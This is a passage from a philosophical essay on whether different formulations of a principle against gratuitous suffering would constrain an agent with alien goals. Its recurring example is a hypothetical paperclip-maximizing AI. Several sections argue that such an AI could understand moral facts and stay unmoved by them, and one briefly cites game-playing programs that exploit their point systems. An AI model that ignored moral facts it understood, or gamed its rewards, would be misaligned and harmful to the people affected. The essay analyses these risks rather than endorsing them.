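Nagel also imagines a patient being treated for severe burns after a fire. The patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to want one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel calls the question crazy and answers that the reason is the awfulness of the neighbour's pain, which is just as bad as the patient's own.

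Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that this doesn't follow. Two pains may be equally awful for the people who have them, but this gives outsiders a reason only if awfulness is already agent-neutral, which is what Nagel set out to show. The objection seems correct, although Nagel was open about the gap. He says he finds the claim self-evident and so has trouble finding anything more certain to support it, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who deny it. Most people will probably agree with him about the burns ward, but someone who felt no concern for the neighbour would find little in the lecture to change their mind.

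Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, reconstructs Derek Parfit's argument about one's own future agony. Parfit's target is subjectivism about reasons, roughly the view that what people have reason to do depends on what they want, or would want after thinking it over with full information. Parfit holds that everyone has a reason now to avoid agony later. But a person, like the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, might not care now about later agony, even after informed deliberation. Subjectivists would then have to say that this person has no reason now to avoid it, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false.

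Sobel agrees that we have reasons to avoid future agony but thinks subjectivists can explain them. Parfit himself holds that no sensation is bad on its own, and that agony is bad because it involves having a sensation one intensely dislikes. Sobel thinks this dislike looks very much like a desire, and an unusually well-informed one, since nobody knows what a pain is like better than the person feeling it. Subjectivists could therefore base the reason to avoid future agony on the sufferer's attitude. Parfit answers that subjectivists may count only what people want now, and nobody can yet dislike a pain that hasn't started. Sobel thinks this defines subjectivism too narrowly.

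It is hard to say whether Sobel or Parfit is right, but the answer matters less for the principle than one might expect. If Sobel is right, the reason to avoid agony comes from the attitudes of the person who will suffer it, which gives a paperclip maker no reason to care about somebody else's agony. If Parfit is right, reasons needn't come from desires, but the paperclip maker has a reason to spare others only if something like Nagel's further step is also correct.

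Sharon Street takes the other side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, describes the two ways Street fills in Parfit's example. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he desperately regrets the operation he arranged on Monday. He is then almost two agents, with the Monday one plotting against the Tuesday one. In the second, he remains indifferent all through Tuesday. Street imagines a man, Indy, who regularly becomes detached from pain on that day, like a monk who has learned to distance himself from the heat of coals. Described like this, Indy no longer seems so irrational.

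Chappell replies that Indy no longer seems to be in agony either. He proposes a machine that could give Indy the full experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If Indy would choose this over moderate suffering on a real Wednesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's original man. If he wouldn't, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and has merely been lucky enough not to have any.

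This is a good objection to the example, but a weaker one to the idea that a coherent agent might lack a concern humans find obvious. The paperclip maker is a much easier case for Street than Indy is. It needn't treat one day of the week differently from the others or be indifferent to its own agony, and it may never feel pain at all. It doesn't care about other people's pain, and nobody could show that this makes its preferences inconsistent. Nagel wouldn't try to, since he says that an unreasonable view need not be inconsistent.

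### Pains and pianists

Even if Nagel is right that the paperclip maker has a reason to prevent agony, whatever it wants, paperclips might still be worth pursuing. Nagel thinks that most human values are unlike the value of relief from pain. A person who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as the reason to get rid of a headache, but other people have little or no reason to care whether the person succeeds. Nagel says that there is nothing incoherent in wanting to play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart, though someone would have to be deranged to think it mattered impersonally whether he could.

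Nagel also admits that he can't see the point of running twenty-six miles without stopping. He says the people who want to do this have reasons, but only within a system of values "completely alien" to him. A correct objective view has to leave room for such things without endorsing them. It is hard to see why it should leave room for marathons but not for paperclips. Nagel doesn't find it plausible that all ends without impersonal value are worthless and that everybody should give them up, a position he attributes to "some utilitarian extremist".

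Nagel's rough rule is that desires people simply find themselves with, such as wanting a pain to stop, tend to give everyone reasons to help, while desires people adopt give reasons mainly to those who adopt them. A machine built to want paperclips never adopted that desire, so the rule, taken literally, implies that everyone has some reason to help it. Nagel would presumably reject this conclusion. He stresses that the rule is rough, and anyone can see that a headache is bad without sharing the sufferer's values, which can't be said of a paperclip shortage. The philosopher Thomas Hill doubts that the contrast between pains and projects holds in general. If it doesn't, there may be many more reasons to weigh against one another.

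An agent's aims do need to be weighed against the suffering they cause. If you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, Nagel thinks you should give it to whichever of you is in much worse pain. This is a way to compare one pain with another, but not to decide how many of the neighbours' headaches an hour of piano practice can justify. Nagel thinks people may pursue their own aims to some extent even when this makes others worse off, but he doesn't say how far. So an agent could accept that agony is bad in itself and that it has a reason to prevent it, and still conclude that its own projects give it a stronger reason to go ahead. Even this would improve on the waste-only reading, under which suffering never counts against any gain, however small.

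### Rowe and the goods that God might lose

Nagel mentions that agony might turn out not to be bad if it plays an essential part in some cosmic order that humans can't grasp. He sets this possibility aside because nobody has solved the problem of evil, the difficulty of reconciling a perfect God with the suffering in the world. Philosophers who work on that problem often use the word "gratuitous", and they don't define it by what anybody wants.

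Rowe (1991), in *Ruminations about evil*, calls an evil gratuitous if an all-powerful and all-knowing being could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing another evil at least as bad. His most famous example is a fawn that is terribly burned in a forest fire and takes days to die. According to *Is Theism Compatible with Gratuitous Evil?* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1999), Rowe argues that such intense suffering exists, that God would have prevented it, and that God therefore does not exist.

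On the waste-only reading, someone could say that the fawn's agony was necessary because God wanted a fawn to burn in agony. Nobody would accept this as a defence of God. Anyone answering Rowe has to say what good the suffering might serve, or explain why humans shouldn't expect to know. The waste-only reading gets the meaning of "gratuitous" wrong here, as it did with the torturer. God's power makes the standard for necessity stricter. A surgeon on a ship has to use whatever is on board, but an omnipotent being could save the patient painlessly. Such a being can call suffering necessary only when it is logically impossible to get the good without it.

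Rowe's definition still leaves people to decide what the greater goods are and how much suffering each outweighs. Rowe was also replying to the philosopher William Hasker, who thought that God would be justified in permitting some gratuitous evil. So there may be a good enough reason to permit suffering even when preventing it would lose no greater good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, arguments like Rowe's normally assume that some moral judgements are objectively true. Someone who denies this can still use such an argument to show believers that their own beliefs conflict, but only because the believers already accept the values in question.

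The argument also depends on God's perfect goodness, which the same encyclopedia entry lists separately from unlimited power and knowledge. If the being were not good, the fawn's suffering could still fit Rowe's definition of gratuitous, but we would have no reason to expect the being to prevent it. The fawn's death would then not be evidence against the being's existence.

### An open list of ends or a fixed one

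Suppose people agree to forbid suffering that serves no worthwhile end, and let each agent judge which ends are worthwhile. This would make some difference among humans, who often want things they don't think are worth much. The cat-kicker might admit, if asked, that his fun isn't worth the cat's pain. But an agent may want only what it considers worthwhile. A paperclip maker of that kind could accept the new wording and behave exactly as before.

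Suppose instead that people list the worthwhile ends, which might include saving lives, preserving health, relieving pain and gaining knowledge. The principle would then forbid a great deal, including any suffering caused to make useless paperclips. But anyone who accepted it would also have to accept the list, which contains most of what people disagree about. A farmer would want to add the pleasure of eating meat, and Francione would reject a list that included it. The near-universal agreement was about a principle that came without a list. A paperclip maker that accepted the list would have to agree that making paperclips doesn't justify hurting anyone. An agent willing to agree to that would already share a large part of human morality, and the principle against gratuitous suffering would be only a small part of what made it safe.

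A list of worthwhile ends is also not enough without some way of comparing them. An agent that cares only about knowledge has a worthwhile end, but it might torture any number of people to learn something trivial.

One compromise is to list only the ends that never make suffering necessary, which is roughly what Bilchitz does with pleasure and profit. People may find it easier to agree on bad reasons than on good ones, since hardly anybody will defend spite. But this works because most people care much more about other things, and can give up the forbidden ends without giving up what they live for. Traditional lists of vices don't mention making paperclips, so the paperclip maker could continue under one of them, and it would have no reason to accept a list that did forbid it.

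A realist has a better answer, which is that the dilemma confuses what the principle forbids with what people who accept it believe. Cooks could agree not to serve poisonous mushrooms long before anyone knew which mushrooms were poisonous, and a cook who served death caps in good faith still broke the rule. Similarly, if only some ends really are worthwhile, the principle has always forbidden suffering for the sake of the rest, and an agent that thinks paperclips justify agony is mistaken. The principle can then be strict even though people agree on little beyond its wording.

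If there are facts about which ends are worthwhile, this reply seems right, and it preserves the content of the principle. But people relying on the agreement are safe only if the agent can tell which ends are worthwhile. Experience eventually corrects mistakes about which mushrooms are safe to eat, but it is less clear what would correct a mistake about ends. Street has argued that evolution and other natural causes explain our values without moral facts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those facts. Nagel is less worried. He points out that people also disagree about scientific and historical questions when their interests are at stake, and he thinks the agreement they do reach in ethics suggests that they are investigating something real. His argument is most persuasive about agony, which everyone who feels it wants to end, and less persuasive about which projects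 are worth having, where he expects people to go on differing.

### Knowing which ends are worthwhile and not caring

A cook may also know which mushrooms are poisonous and serve them anyway. Similarly, the paperclip maker might learn the whole truth about value, including that no number of paperclips justifies a minute of agony, and treat it as irrelevant to what it does. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if we know many objective truths about what we ought to do, knowing them doesn't settle what to do. If that is right, there could be moral facts that everyone knows but that don't determine how anyone acts.

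David Hume thought that no belief could move anyone to act without an accompanying desire, so a follower of Hume can easily imagine the indifferent paperclip maker. Bostrom argues that such an agent is possible even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but the agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override them. An arbitrarily intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs, or its mind might be so unlike ours that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Bostrom even allows that anyone who *fully* understood the moral facts might have to act on them, but a brilliant planner could still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

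Dung takes from Olle Häggström the argument that moral realism and internalism would together make a superintelligence moral. This argument needs the strong form of internalism. Many philosophers hold only a weaker form, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other desires can defeat that motivation. An agent with alien goals may be neither psychologically normal nor practically rational. Even defenders of the strong form can admit that there are amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. They can say that an amoralist who calls something "wrong" is only reporting what others count as wrong, as an anthropologist might report that a certain food is forbidden. A machine could use "gratuitous" in the same way, correctly classifying all the suffering it causes without being moved to prevent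 any of it.

Dung replied to those who put more trust in intelligence itself, such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that a machine able to question its goals might still have no motive to change them. But humans do sometimes change even their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. One suggestion is that an AI's final goal may be more like the human need for food or air, which nobody reasons their way out of. The comparison is imperfect because hunger strikers do starve themselves, but they still feel hungry, and they need a cause that matters more to them than eating. A machine with only one final goal would have no such cause.

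Railton suggests that moral and non-moral learning have a common root, based partly on evidence that psychopaths tend to have cognitive deficits as well as being indifferent to morality. Dung also mentions psychopaths, as possible examples of people who know what morality requires and don't care. Psychopaths can support both points, because a person could have cognitive deficits and still understand moral rules well enough to describe them. Railton does not claim that an intelligent system without moral sensitivity would be impossible, and evidence from human brains may be a poor guide to machines that learn by other methods. Dung points to game-playing programs that learn to collect points by moving in circles forever, and become very good at it.

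The problem of motivation gets harder as the principle gets stricter. On the waste-only reading, a paperclip maker needs only the faintest dislike of suffering to comply, because it never has to give up a paperclip. If suffering can be necessary only for worthwhile ends, the paperclip maker has to stop whenever making paperclips would hurt anyone, and it needs a motive strong enough to outweigh everything else it wants.

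## The reply that suffering must be in proportion to its purpose

Suppose a company wants to know which of two hay fever tablets makes people less drowsy, and the only experiment that would settle it would leave five hundred monkeys in severe pain for a month. Relieving hay fever is a worthwhile purpose, but most people would still call the pain gratuitous, because being slightly less drowsy isn't worth it. *Proportionality* is the requirement that suffering not be too great for the importance of its purpose. A *legitimate purpose* is one that a law or moral theory accepts as capable of justifying suffering. Such a purpose may justify some suffering but not this much.

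Without proportionality, a legitimate purpose could make any amount of suffering necessary. Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, explores a view of this kind, which he finds in Gandhi. On this view, people may harm insects only when their duties of care require it, and must then harm as few as possible, but they could kill a million animals if a duty of care required it. Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, objects that a parent could then kill a million children to save their own. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), Birch answers that people committed to nonviolence must look for a peaceful solution first, and that conflicts between humans have so many peaceful solutions that people are unlikely to exhaust them. That may well be true, but it protects the children only because a gentler method probably exists.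 Killing a million children would still seem disproportionate if there were no gentler method.

### From "reasonably possible" to "proportionate"

In the 1990s Michael Banner, a theologian who chaired a British committee on the use of animals in science, suggested three principles that people with different moral views might all accept. Birch sets them out in *The Edge of Sentience*. First, some harms are too bad ever to inflict on an animal. Second, any lesser harm needs a justification, and the good that people can realistically hope to achieve must outweigh it. Third, people should keep even a justified harm as small as is reasonably possible.

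The requirement that the good outweigh the harm would rule out the hay fever experiment. The word "realistically" matters because a researcher can nearly always hope for a cure. The absolute ban on the worst harms goes beyond proportionality, because it applies no matter how much good the harm would do.

Birch wants a principle much like Banner's, but he thinks "reasonably possible" is the wrong standard because it is always reasonably possible to stop what one is doing. People could stop farming animals and experimenting on them, give up driving to spare the animals that cars hit, or all become Jains. There is no consensus that they should, so they haven't agreed to do everything that is reasonably possible. In his later reply to Pepper and other critics, Birch adds that people who promise to reduce harm "as far as possible" usually mean as far as their other ethical commitments allow. He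 thinks they should say what those commitments are and why they outweigh the duty not to harm.

Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "err on the side of caution" could describe anything from a tiny gesture to a complete change in how people live. He prefers to say that people should take proportionate steps to prevent suffering, meaning steps that do enough given how strong the reasons for the activity are and how severe and prolonged the suffering may be. On his definition, suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if the people responsible take less than proportionate precautions.

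Torturing an animal for fun is indefensible because, on every reasonable ethical view, there is at most a very weak reason to do it, and the only proportionate response is to stop. But at least one reasonable view supplies a strong reason for farming, and at least one does for animal research. A farmer or scientist therefore causes gratuitous suffering only if they do too little to prevent suffering, and deciding how much is enough requires a much longer discussion.

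This definition is rather generous to the farmer, because farming counts as defensible if even one reasonable view supports it. Like necessity, defensibility depends on how one describes the activity. The hay fever company could call its experiment medical research, while its critics could call it hurting monkeys for slightly better tablets. Birch could reply that under either description the company has to show that it has done enough, and that sometimes only cancelling the experiment would be enough. That seems right, but then the verdict depends on what counts as enough.

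Birch acknowledges that "enough" is vague, though some cases are clear, such as an owner who follows all the vet's advice in caring for a sick pet. He thinks people from any reasonable tradition can accept a duty to take proportionate steps. Utilitarians and defenders of animal rights agree on this duty but disagree about which steps it requires. Utilitarians would calculate utility to decide what is enough, while defenders of animal rights would demand a great deal more than most people do. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, call it a truism that people should not take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, and say that its practical implications depend on what counts as excessive.

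### Four tests for a precaution

For unclear cases, Birch proposes citizens' panels of at least 150 people, chosen at random to resemble the population. Members would hear from experts, discuss the evidence in groups of ten to twenty-five, and then vote. Their job would be to review a shortlist of possible precautions and reject any that fails one of four tests.

A precaution is *permissible in principle* if it could be acceptable in the right circumstances, given the law and the panel's values. One that violated an absolute human right, such as freedom from slavery, would fail this test. A precaution is *adequate* if it reduces the risk of suffering to an acceptable level or, if nothing can do that, reduces it as much as any permissible option would. It is *reasonably necessary* if it imposes no harms or burdens beyond those reasonably needed to make it adequate. It is *consistent* if the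 panel can reconcile it with how society handles other risks, including any new risk that the precaution creates. The panel may break with past practice if it can justify doing so.

Birch himself proposes banning cooks from boiling crabs and lobsters alive without stunning them first. He doesn't take the proposal through each of the tests, but his evidence is detailed enough to show how a panel might do so. When researchers recorded nervous activity in crustaceans dropped into boiling water, they found that it surged at once and continued for more than a minute, sometimes for two and a half. Electrical stunning greatly weakened the response to boiling but did not eliminate it. Birch would therefore like people to stun the animal and kill it quickly by mechanical means before boiling it. For a lobster, the mechanical method is to cut along its chain of nerve centres with a sharp knife, which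 can still take up to ten seconds.

Suppose the panel can leave the law alone, require stunning, require stunning followed by the knife, or ban the sale of crabs and lobsters. All four options are probably permissible in principle, since nobody has an absolute right to eat lobster. If the panel thinks two minutes in boiling water is an unacceptable risk to take with an animal that may feel it, leaving the law alone is inadequate. Stunning alone may be inadequate too, because it causes something like a seizure, and scientists don't know what that feels like or whether the animal is unconscious afterwards. If stunning followed by the knife is adequate, a ban fails the test of reasonable necessity, because it would take away people's livelihoods when the risk can be made acceptable without it.

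To check for consistency, the panel could look at how the law treats other animals. England requires slaughterhouse workers to hold a certificate of competence, which takes three months of training, but anyone can order a live lobster online and kill it however they like. Birch suggests a one-day course for people who kill crustaceans. The panel would also have to make sure cooks did not respond to the new rule by freezing crabs, which take over an hour to die that way and shed their limbs.

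This is a sensible way to decide, and it would probably produce a better law than the present one. But the outcome depends largely on what the panel finds acceptable. A panel that valued traditional cooking highly enough might accept two minutes of possible pain and leave the law unchanged, while a panel of Jains might accept only a total ban.

Birch also applies "necessity" differently from Bilchitz. In Bilchitz's test, a judge asks whether the animal's suffering is necessary for the human purpose, whereas Birch's panel asks whether a restriction on humans is necessary for reducing the suffering. Birch's necessity test therefore protects the cook from excessive rules, while the crab's protection depends on the adequacy test. A precaution can also be ruled out at the start for violating human rights, but Birch gives animals nothing like Banner's absolute ban on the worst harms, although a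 panel could vote for one.

### The price of consensus

Birch admits that consensus principles about suffering are very thin and don't strongly constrain what people do. Someone could still argue that low-welfare farming is practically necessary for a legitimate aim, such as keeping meat production economically viable. He accepts this because he wants a whole society to agree on what to do about beings that may or may not be sentient, and some people would reject a more demanding principle. *Unnecessary Suffering* took a similar position decades earlier, conceding that more robust principles could be formulated but finding significant grounds to doubt them.

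The legal scholar John Adenitire admires Birch's book but worries that seeking common ground among deeply divergent views will yield only a minimal standard of protection, because the views that demand least will limit what everyone can accept. He thinks Birch risks lowering the standard further by including academic positions that deny animals any moral status. Adenitire would prefer to give animals rights, which he considers a stronger protection, though one that people are less likely to adopt.

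Birch's book partly answers Adenitire's criticism. He presents the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering as a minimum, and everyone has to agree only on that duty and on a fair way of applying it. The panel can then decide by majority vote, so it may choose strict precautions that some reasonable people oppose. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to the principle than to the panel's verdicts.

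The panels' verdicts may still change little. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, expect citizens' panels to stick to tradition and protect established human interests. Birch also limits what a panel may settle. The philosopher Cristina Lafont imagines a panel that hears all the arguments and concludes that the law should make everyone vegan, while the public remains unconvinced. Birch replies that deferring to a panel on such a law would never be appropriate, because the law would be so far from any existing consensus. This is reasonable in a democracy, since people will not let 150 strangers decide what they eat. Still, Adenitire's worry seems justified here, because a panel could make farming less cruel but could not end it, however disproportionate its members found the suffering.

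Birch has since argued that rights would not work for insects. A single insect hardly threatens anyone's health or food, so people who kill a swarm because of the damage it does as a whole are not treating each insect as having a robust right to life. Pepper disagrees, and in any case the argument has little bearing on cows, because it concerns animals that do their damage as a swarm.

### Where the weights come from

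Proportionality requires more of an agent than the waste-only reading does, because the agent must sometimes give up some of its other goals to prevent suffering. But proportionality doesn't specify how much the agent must give up. An agent's *weight on suffering* is how much of its other goals it would give up to prevent one unit of suffering. An agent with a small enough weight could compare the suffering with the purpose, as proportionality requires, and still accept 900,000 units of suffering for the extra hundredth of a unit of product in the earlier example.

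Agents who give suffering the same weight could still disagree when they are unsure whether a crab feels anything. One might discount the crab's pain according to the probability that it exists, while another might give up a great deal to rule out the worst possibility. Zuradzki, another commentator on Birch's book, thinks that Birch should distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion, because they have different implications for policy.

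Birch doubts that experts can calculate the correct weights. Some of his colleagues at the London School of Economics recommend measuring the effects of every policy in WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years. Birch objects that this assumes the quality of people's experiences is all that matters in public policy, which many people reasonably deny. It is also unclear how to convert one species' WELLBYs into another's. He asks whether a dog's WELLBY should count the same as a human's or seven times as much, and says there isn't enough reason to favour any particular rule.

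Experts who choose a rule anyway impose their own values on everyone else, often without noticing. Birch's example is the advice to close British schools in March 2020. The advisers assumed that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse than the harm to children. They may have been right, but nobody had asked the public. Birch doesn't think moral philosophers should set the weights either, because he sees no reason to believe they have special insight into which are correct. So he wants scientists to estimate the risks and citizens to decide which risks are acceptable. *Sentience and society*, a commentary in the journal Mind & Language, warns that this division of labour does not sufficiently account for the values in the science itself. If so, experts may influence the weights before the citizens' panel meets.

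Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that the framework's practical results depend almost entirely on standards of proportionality that Birch leaves to a committee, and therefore on who sits on it. An ordinary panel would never think it proportionate to flatten London to prevent the deaths of all the insects that die there every year. But suppose each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, the probability that it is sentient, and how sentient it would be. There are about ten billion billion insects. If they had a 10 per cent chance of being one-millionth as sentient as humans, they would have about a hundred representatives for every human one, and the panel might judge flattening London proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also imagine a visitor from space who knows human science and the whole range of human ethical views, and who must balance the interests of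 everything on Earth that may be sentient. They think it is far from clear that the visitor would put humans first.

Birch allows a panel to add members to speak for animals, or in future for AI systems, but does not require it to. His reason is that a society of humans has to start from where it is, and that any decision to represent a wider range of interests must realistically come from humans. This is a good answer to the question of how a government should make policy, but it is hard to see why the amount of suffering a purpose can justify should depend on which species is already on the panel.

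### An agent outside the society

A panel can settle the weights for a society because its members share enough values for a question about "our shared values" to have an answer. It can also do so because its members resemble the people who will have to live under the decision, which gives the losing side some reason to accept it, and because they share a government that can turn their recommendation into law.

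An agent with alien goals might share none of this. Humans could appoint somebody to represent its interests, but the agent would still need a reason to accept the outcome. Birch appeals to democratic legitimacy, which will persuade people who think that members of a society should settle their conflicts together. He does not claim that panels discover the correct weights, and he is inclined to reject moral realism. A realist could at least tell the agent that its weights were mistaken, even if the agent disagreed.

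Birch follows this reasoning far enough to say that if a panel deliberated properly and decided that there should be no limit on torturing octopuses, he would accept that verdict for public policy, though not for his private life. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he predicts that an informed panel anywhere in the world would recognize some limits on how people may treat animals. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, by contrast, once wrote that it would be a serious moral perversion to think we must take account of invertebrates' suffering, and suspected that most ordinary people would agree. Birch's prediction is probably right, but it is only about human beings.

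Birch suggests that people who must decide without a panel, such as a chef or the head of a technology start-up, ask whether they could justify their decision to one. He considers this a poor substitute for a panel. An outsider could ask the same question, and a very intelligent one might predict the panel's verdict better than the chef could. But like the amoralist, it could know the verdict and ignore it, unless humans could penalize it for doing so.

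Fear of punishment can be enough. A seafood company that cares nothing for lobsters will still stun them if it would otherwise lose its licence. A society strong enough to enforce its rules can therefore impose its weights on agents that don't share them.

### The burden of proof

Fox proposes that whoever causes the suffering should bear the burden of proof. This would stop people from benefiting from ignorance. Birch has heard people in the shellfish industry defend cutting off shrimps' eyestalks by saying there is no proof that it causes suffering. If critics have to supply the proof, the practice may continue forever, because we may never be able to prove what a shrimp feels.

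Birch would put the burden on producers, just as drug companies must pay for trials of their own medicines. A company that wanted to farm a species not covered by welfare rules would have to pay independent experts to write a code of practice, then let inspectors check that it followed the code. He doubts that an octopus farm could ever meet a reasonable standard. Octopuses are solitary and injure one another when crowded, and keeping each in its own tank, with shelter and things to explore, would cost a business too much.

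Fischer and colleagues argue that an animal's meeting five of eight criteria, such as having receptors for harmful stimuli and tending its wounds, is enough evidence of suffering to call for precautions. They note that the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, when the evidence showed with high confidence that adult birds met only three of the eight. If that decision was right, it is hard to argue that five is too few. The evidence now shows that adult cockroaches and flies meet six.

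Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution alone does not determine who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who most fears hurting fish will want to forbid fishing until there is good evidence that it is harmless, while someone who most fears wrongly restricting liberty will want to allow it until there is good evidence that fish feel pain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason why either fear should always take priority.

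Fox's proposal is more persuasive when everyone already knows that the victim suffers. Since suffering needs a good enough reason, it seems fair to expect the reason from whoever causes it, who usually knows best what it was for. But somebody must still decide whether the reason is good enough. The hay fever company might prove that its experiment would make the tablets slightly better, and a citizens' panel could accept the proof and still refuse permission. If the company judged its own case, it could accept the same proof and go ahead. A powerful paperclip maker would also be judging its own case, so it could document how many extra paperclips the suffering had made possible and conclude that it had met the burden of proof.

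## The reply that some suffering cannot be justified by anyone else's purposes

The monkeys in the hay fever experiment suffer so that somebody else can feel less drowsy, and some people object to this however well the tablets work. Fox, for example, complained that research animals bear the harm while others get the benefits. If these critics are right, nobody has to decide how much hay fever, piano playing or paperclips matter. Perhaps suffering is justified only when the one who suffers benefits from it or agrees to it. Or perhaps no purpose can justify suffering beyond a certain severity, or nothing can justify suffering except preventing worse suffering. A paperclip maker could obey any of these rules without sharing human views about which ends are worthwhile.

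### Suffering for the sufferer's own good

Philosophers of religion have discussed the sufferer's benefit in detail because many of them think a perfectly good God would not hurt one person for the sake of another. In Stump's account, God uses suffering to lead people to salvation. *Suffering for Redemption* (Stump 1985) answers a critic who had compared this God to a man who tortures a child to save the world. Stump replies that the torturer repels us because the child gains from the pain only incidentally, and that a good can justify a child's pain only if it benefits that child. By contrast, nobody condemns parents who put a child with muscular dystrophy through dreadful treatment to give her a few more years of life.

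Jordan (2004), in *Divine love and human suffering*, named this rule "theodical individualism" and advised believers to reject it. Maitzen (2009), in *Ordinary Morality Implies Atheism*, defends a version on which God permits undeserved, involuntary human suffering only if it ultimately produces a net benefit for the sufferer. The suffering itself has to produce the benefit. If I injure you and pay you afterwards, the money may compensate you, but it doesn't justify the injury.

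The benefit must also be large enough. Maitzen imagines a man named Jack who endures unbearable pain because nothing else will get Jill to send him a get-well card. Jill has always ignored him, and he reads her card just before he dies. News of his pain also brings his hospital generous donations, but Maitzen thinks that allowing his suffering would still be unfair to Jack.

Stump later added a requirement about consent. According to Draper's review of her 2010 book *Wandering in Darkness*, Stump thinks that if someone has in no way consented to suffering, only preventing a greater harm to that same person can justify it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has defended a similar rule for how people may treat one another.

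The rule has sensible implications for surgery. The surgeon on the ship may operate without anaesthetic, even on a patient too ill to consent, because the patient would otherwise die. The surgeon may not cut open the prisoner. An adult may choose a painful operation for a straighter nose, but nobody may force one on him on the grounds that he would be happier afterwards.

Vaccination is a harder case for the rule. The rule clearly allows a measles injection, which protects the baby who receives it. But rubella is usually mild in children, and the main reason to vaccinate boys is to protect pregnant women, because the disease can badly harm their babies. A strict version of the rule would therefore forbid the brief pain of the injection if a boy had too little to gain from it, even though it might spare someone else a lifetime of disability.

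The rule would also end most animal research. The hay fever monkeys get nothing from their pain and can't consent to it. Researchers could test a treatment on a dog with cancer if it might help that dog, but they could not give a healthy dog cancer, even to develop a cure for millions of other dogs. Some opponents of animal experiments will welcome this, but the rule demands much more than the principle that nearly everyone accepts.

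### Lots, lifeboats and later consent

In *Theodical Individualism*, Mawson (2011) argues that no such rule applies to human beings. He describes an officer leading a platoon through dangerous country. If one soldier walks well ahead, he may be shot or step on a mine, but the others will probably get through safely. Nobody volunteers, so the officer draws lots and orders a man forward. The man suffers a painful wound and gains nothing from it. Mawson thinks the officer did the right thing, and would have even if the soldiers were all conscripts and the officer had known exactly what would happen.

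In a reply that Mawson quotes, Maitzen says that such choices reflect our limitations. We quarantine people because we can't cure them, and God would not have that excuse. This is a reasonable defence of a rule about God, but it means the rule would not apply to anyone else. A very powerful machine would still not be omnipotent, so it too would sometimes have to choose between victims.

Risky activities cause a similar difficulty. A vaccine may protect a million children and seriously injure one, who gets no benefit from it. If the rule is applied to actual outcomes, it forbids giving the vaccine. It would be better to apply it to each child's prospects beforehand, since every child may be safer with the vaccine than without it. Most drivers could accept roads on the same grounds, but hedgehogs could not, because cars kill them and they don't benefit from roads.

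One could relax the rule by counting consent given later. Mawson describes parents who have a second child partly because its bone marrow could save their first. The donation is painful and must happen within months of birth, when the baby is too young to understand it. The parents will love the child for its own sake, and they know it will grow up glad to have helped. Mawson thinks they may go ahead. He also thinks that, under similar conditions, it would be permissible to let someone torture one child if that were the only way to save three others from being tortured to death. He reports that the philosopher Jerome Gellman has the opposite intuition.

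Later consent is a poor safeguard against a powerful agent, because such an agent might be able to manufacture it. Maitzen points out that adults who were abused as children still have a legitimate complaint, even if they are taking drugs that make them uninterested in complaining. Mawson himself says that agreeing to suffering afterwards doesn't make it voluntary at the time.

The rule also leaves room for disagreement about what benefits people. According to Draper, Stump takes from Thomas Aquinas the view that the best thing for a human being is union with God and the worst is to be without it forever. Someone who believes this can regard a great deal of agony as good for the person suffering it. An agent with alien goals might sincerely believe that the best thing for a human being is to become paperclips. Letting people decide for themselves what benefits them would prevent this for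 competent adults, but someone else would still have to decide for infants and monkeys.

Even a real benefit to the victim may not be enough to justify suffering. Maitzen argues that if God ensured that all undeserved suffering benefited its victims, we would have no duty, apart from God's commands, to stop a father from setting fire to his six-year-old son, as a man did in 1983. Since we plainly have that duty, and a perfect God would have to follow the rule that undeserved suffering must benefit its victim, he concludes that there is no God. *Does Ordinary Morality Imply Atheism?* replies that an act can benefit the person it is done to and still be one that others ought to prevent. If that is right, an agent that hurt people whenever it was good for them would have misunderstood the rule, which sets a condition for justifying suffering but doesn't give permission to inflict it.

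### Causing suffering and allowing it

Stump's second reply to the comparison with the torturer is that the torturer causes the child's pain, whereas the Nazis, not God, caused the suffering at Auschwitz. She compares God to someone facing moral blackmail, who lets others do harm because every available alternative is worse.

If the sufferer-benefit rule applies only to suffering that an agent causes, it allows a paperclip maker to leave people to burn in the house next to its factory. If the rule also applies to suffering that an agent allows, it can be impossible to obey. A doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients in agony must leave one of them in pain for the other's benefit. The natural compromise is to forbid agents from causing suffering that doesn't benefit the sufferer, and to require them to prevent it when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. But an agent that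 wants only paperclips may disagree with other agents about which sacrifices are reasonable.

An agent can accept the principle against unnecessary suffering without accepting any of these forms of the sufferer-benefit rule. Mawson calls the soldier's wound gratuitous for the soldier but not for the platoon, and the principle does not specify whose point of view matters. Under Rowe's definition of gratuitous evil, for example, a greater good can justify suffering no matter who receives that good.

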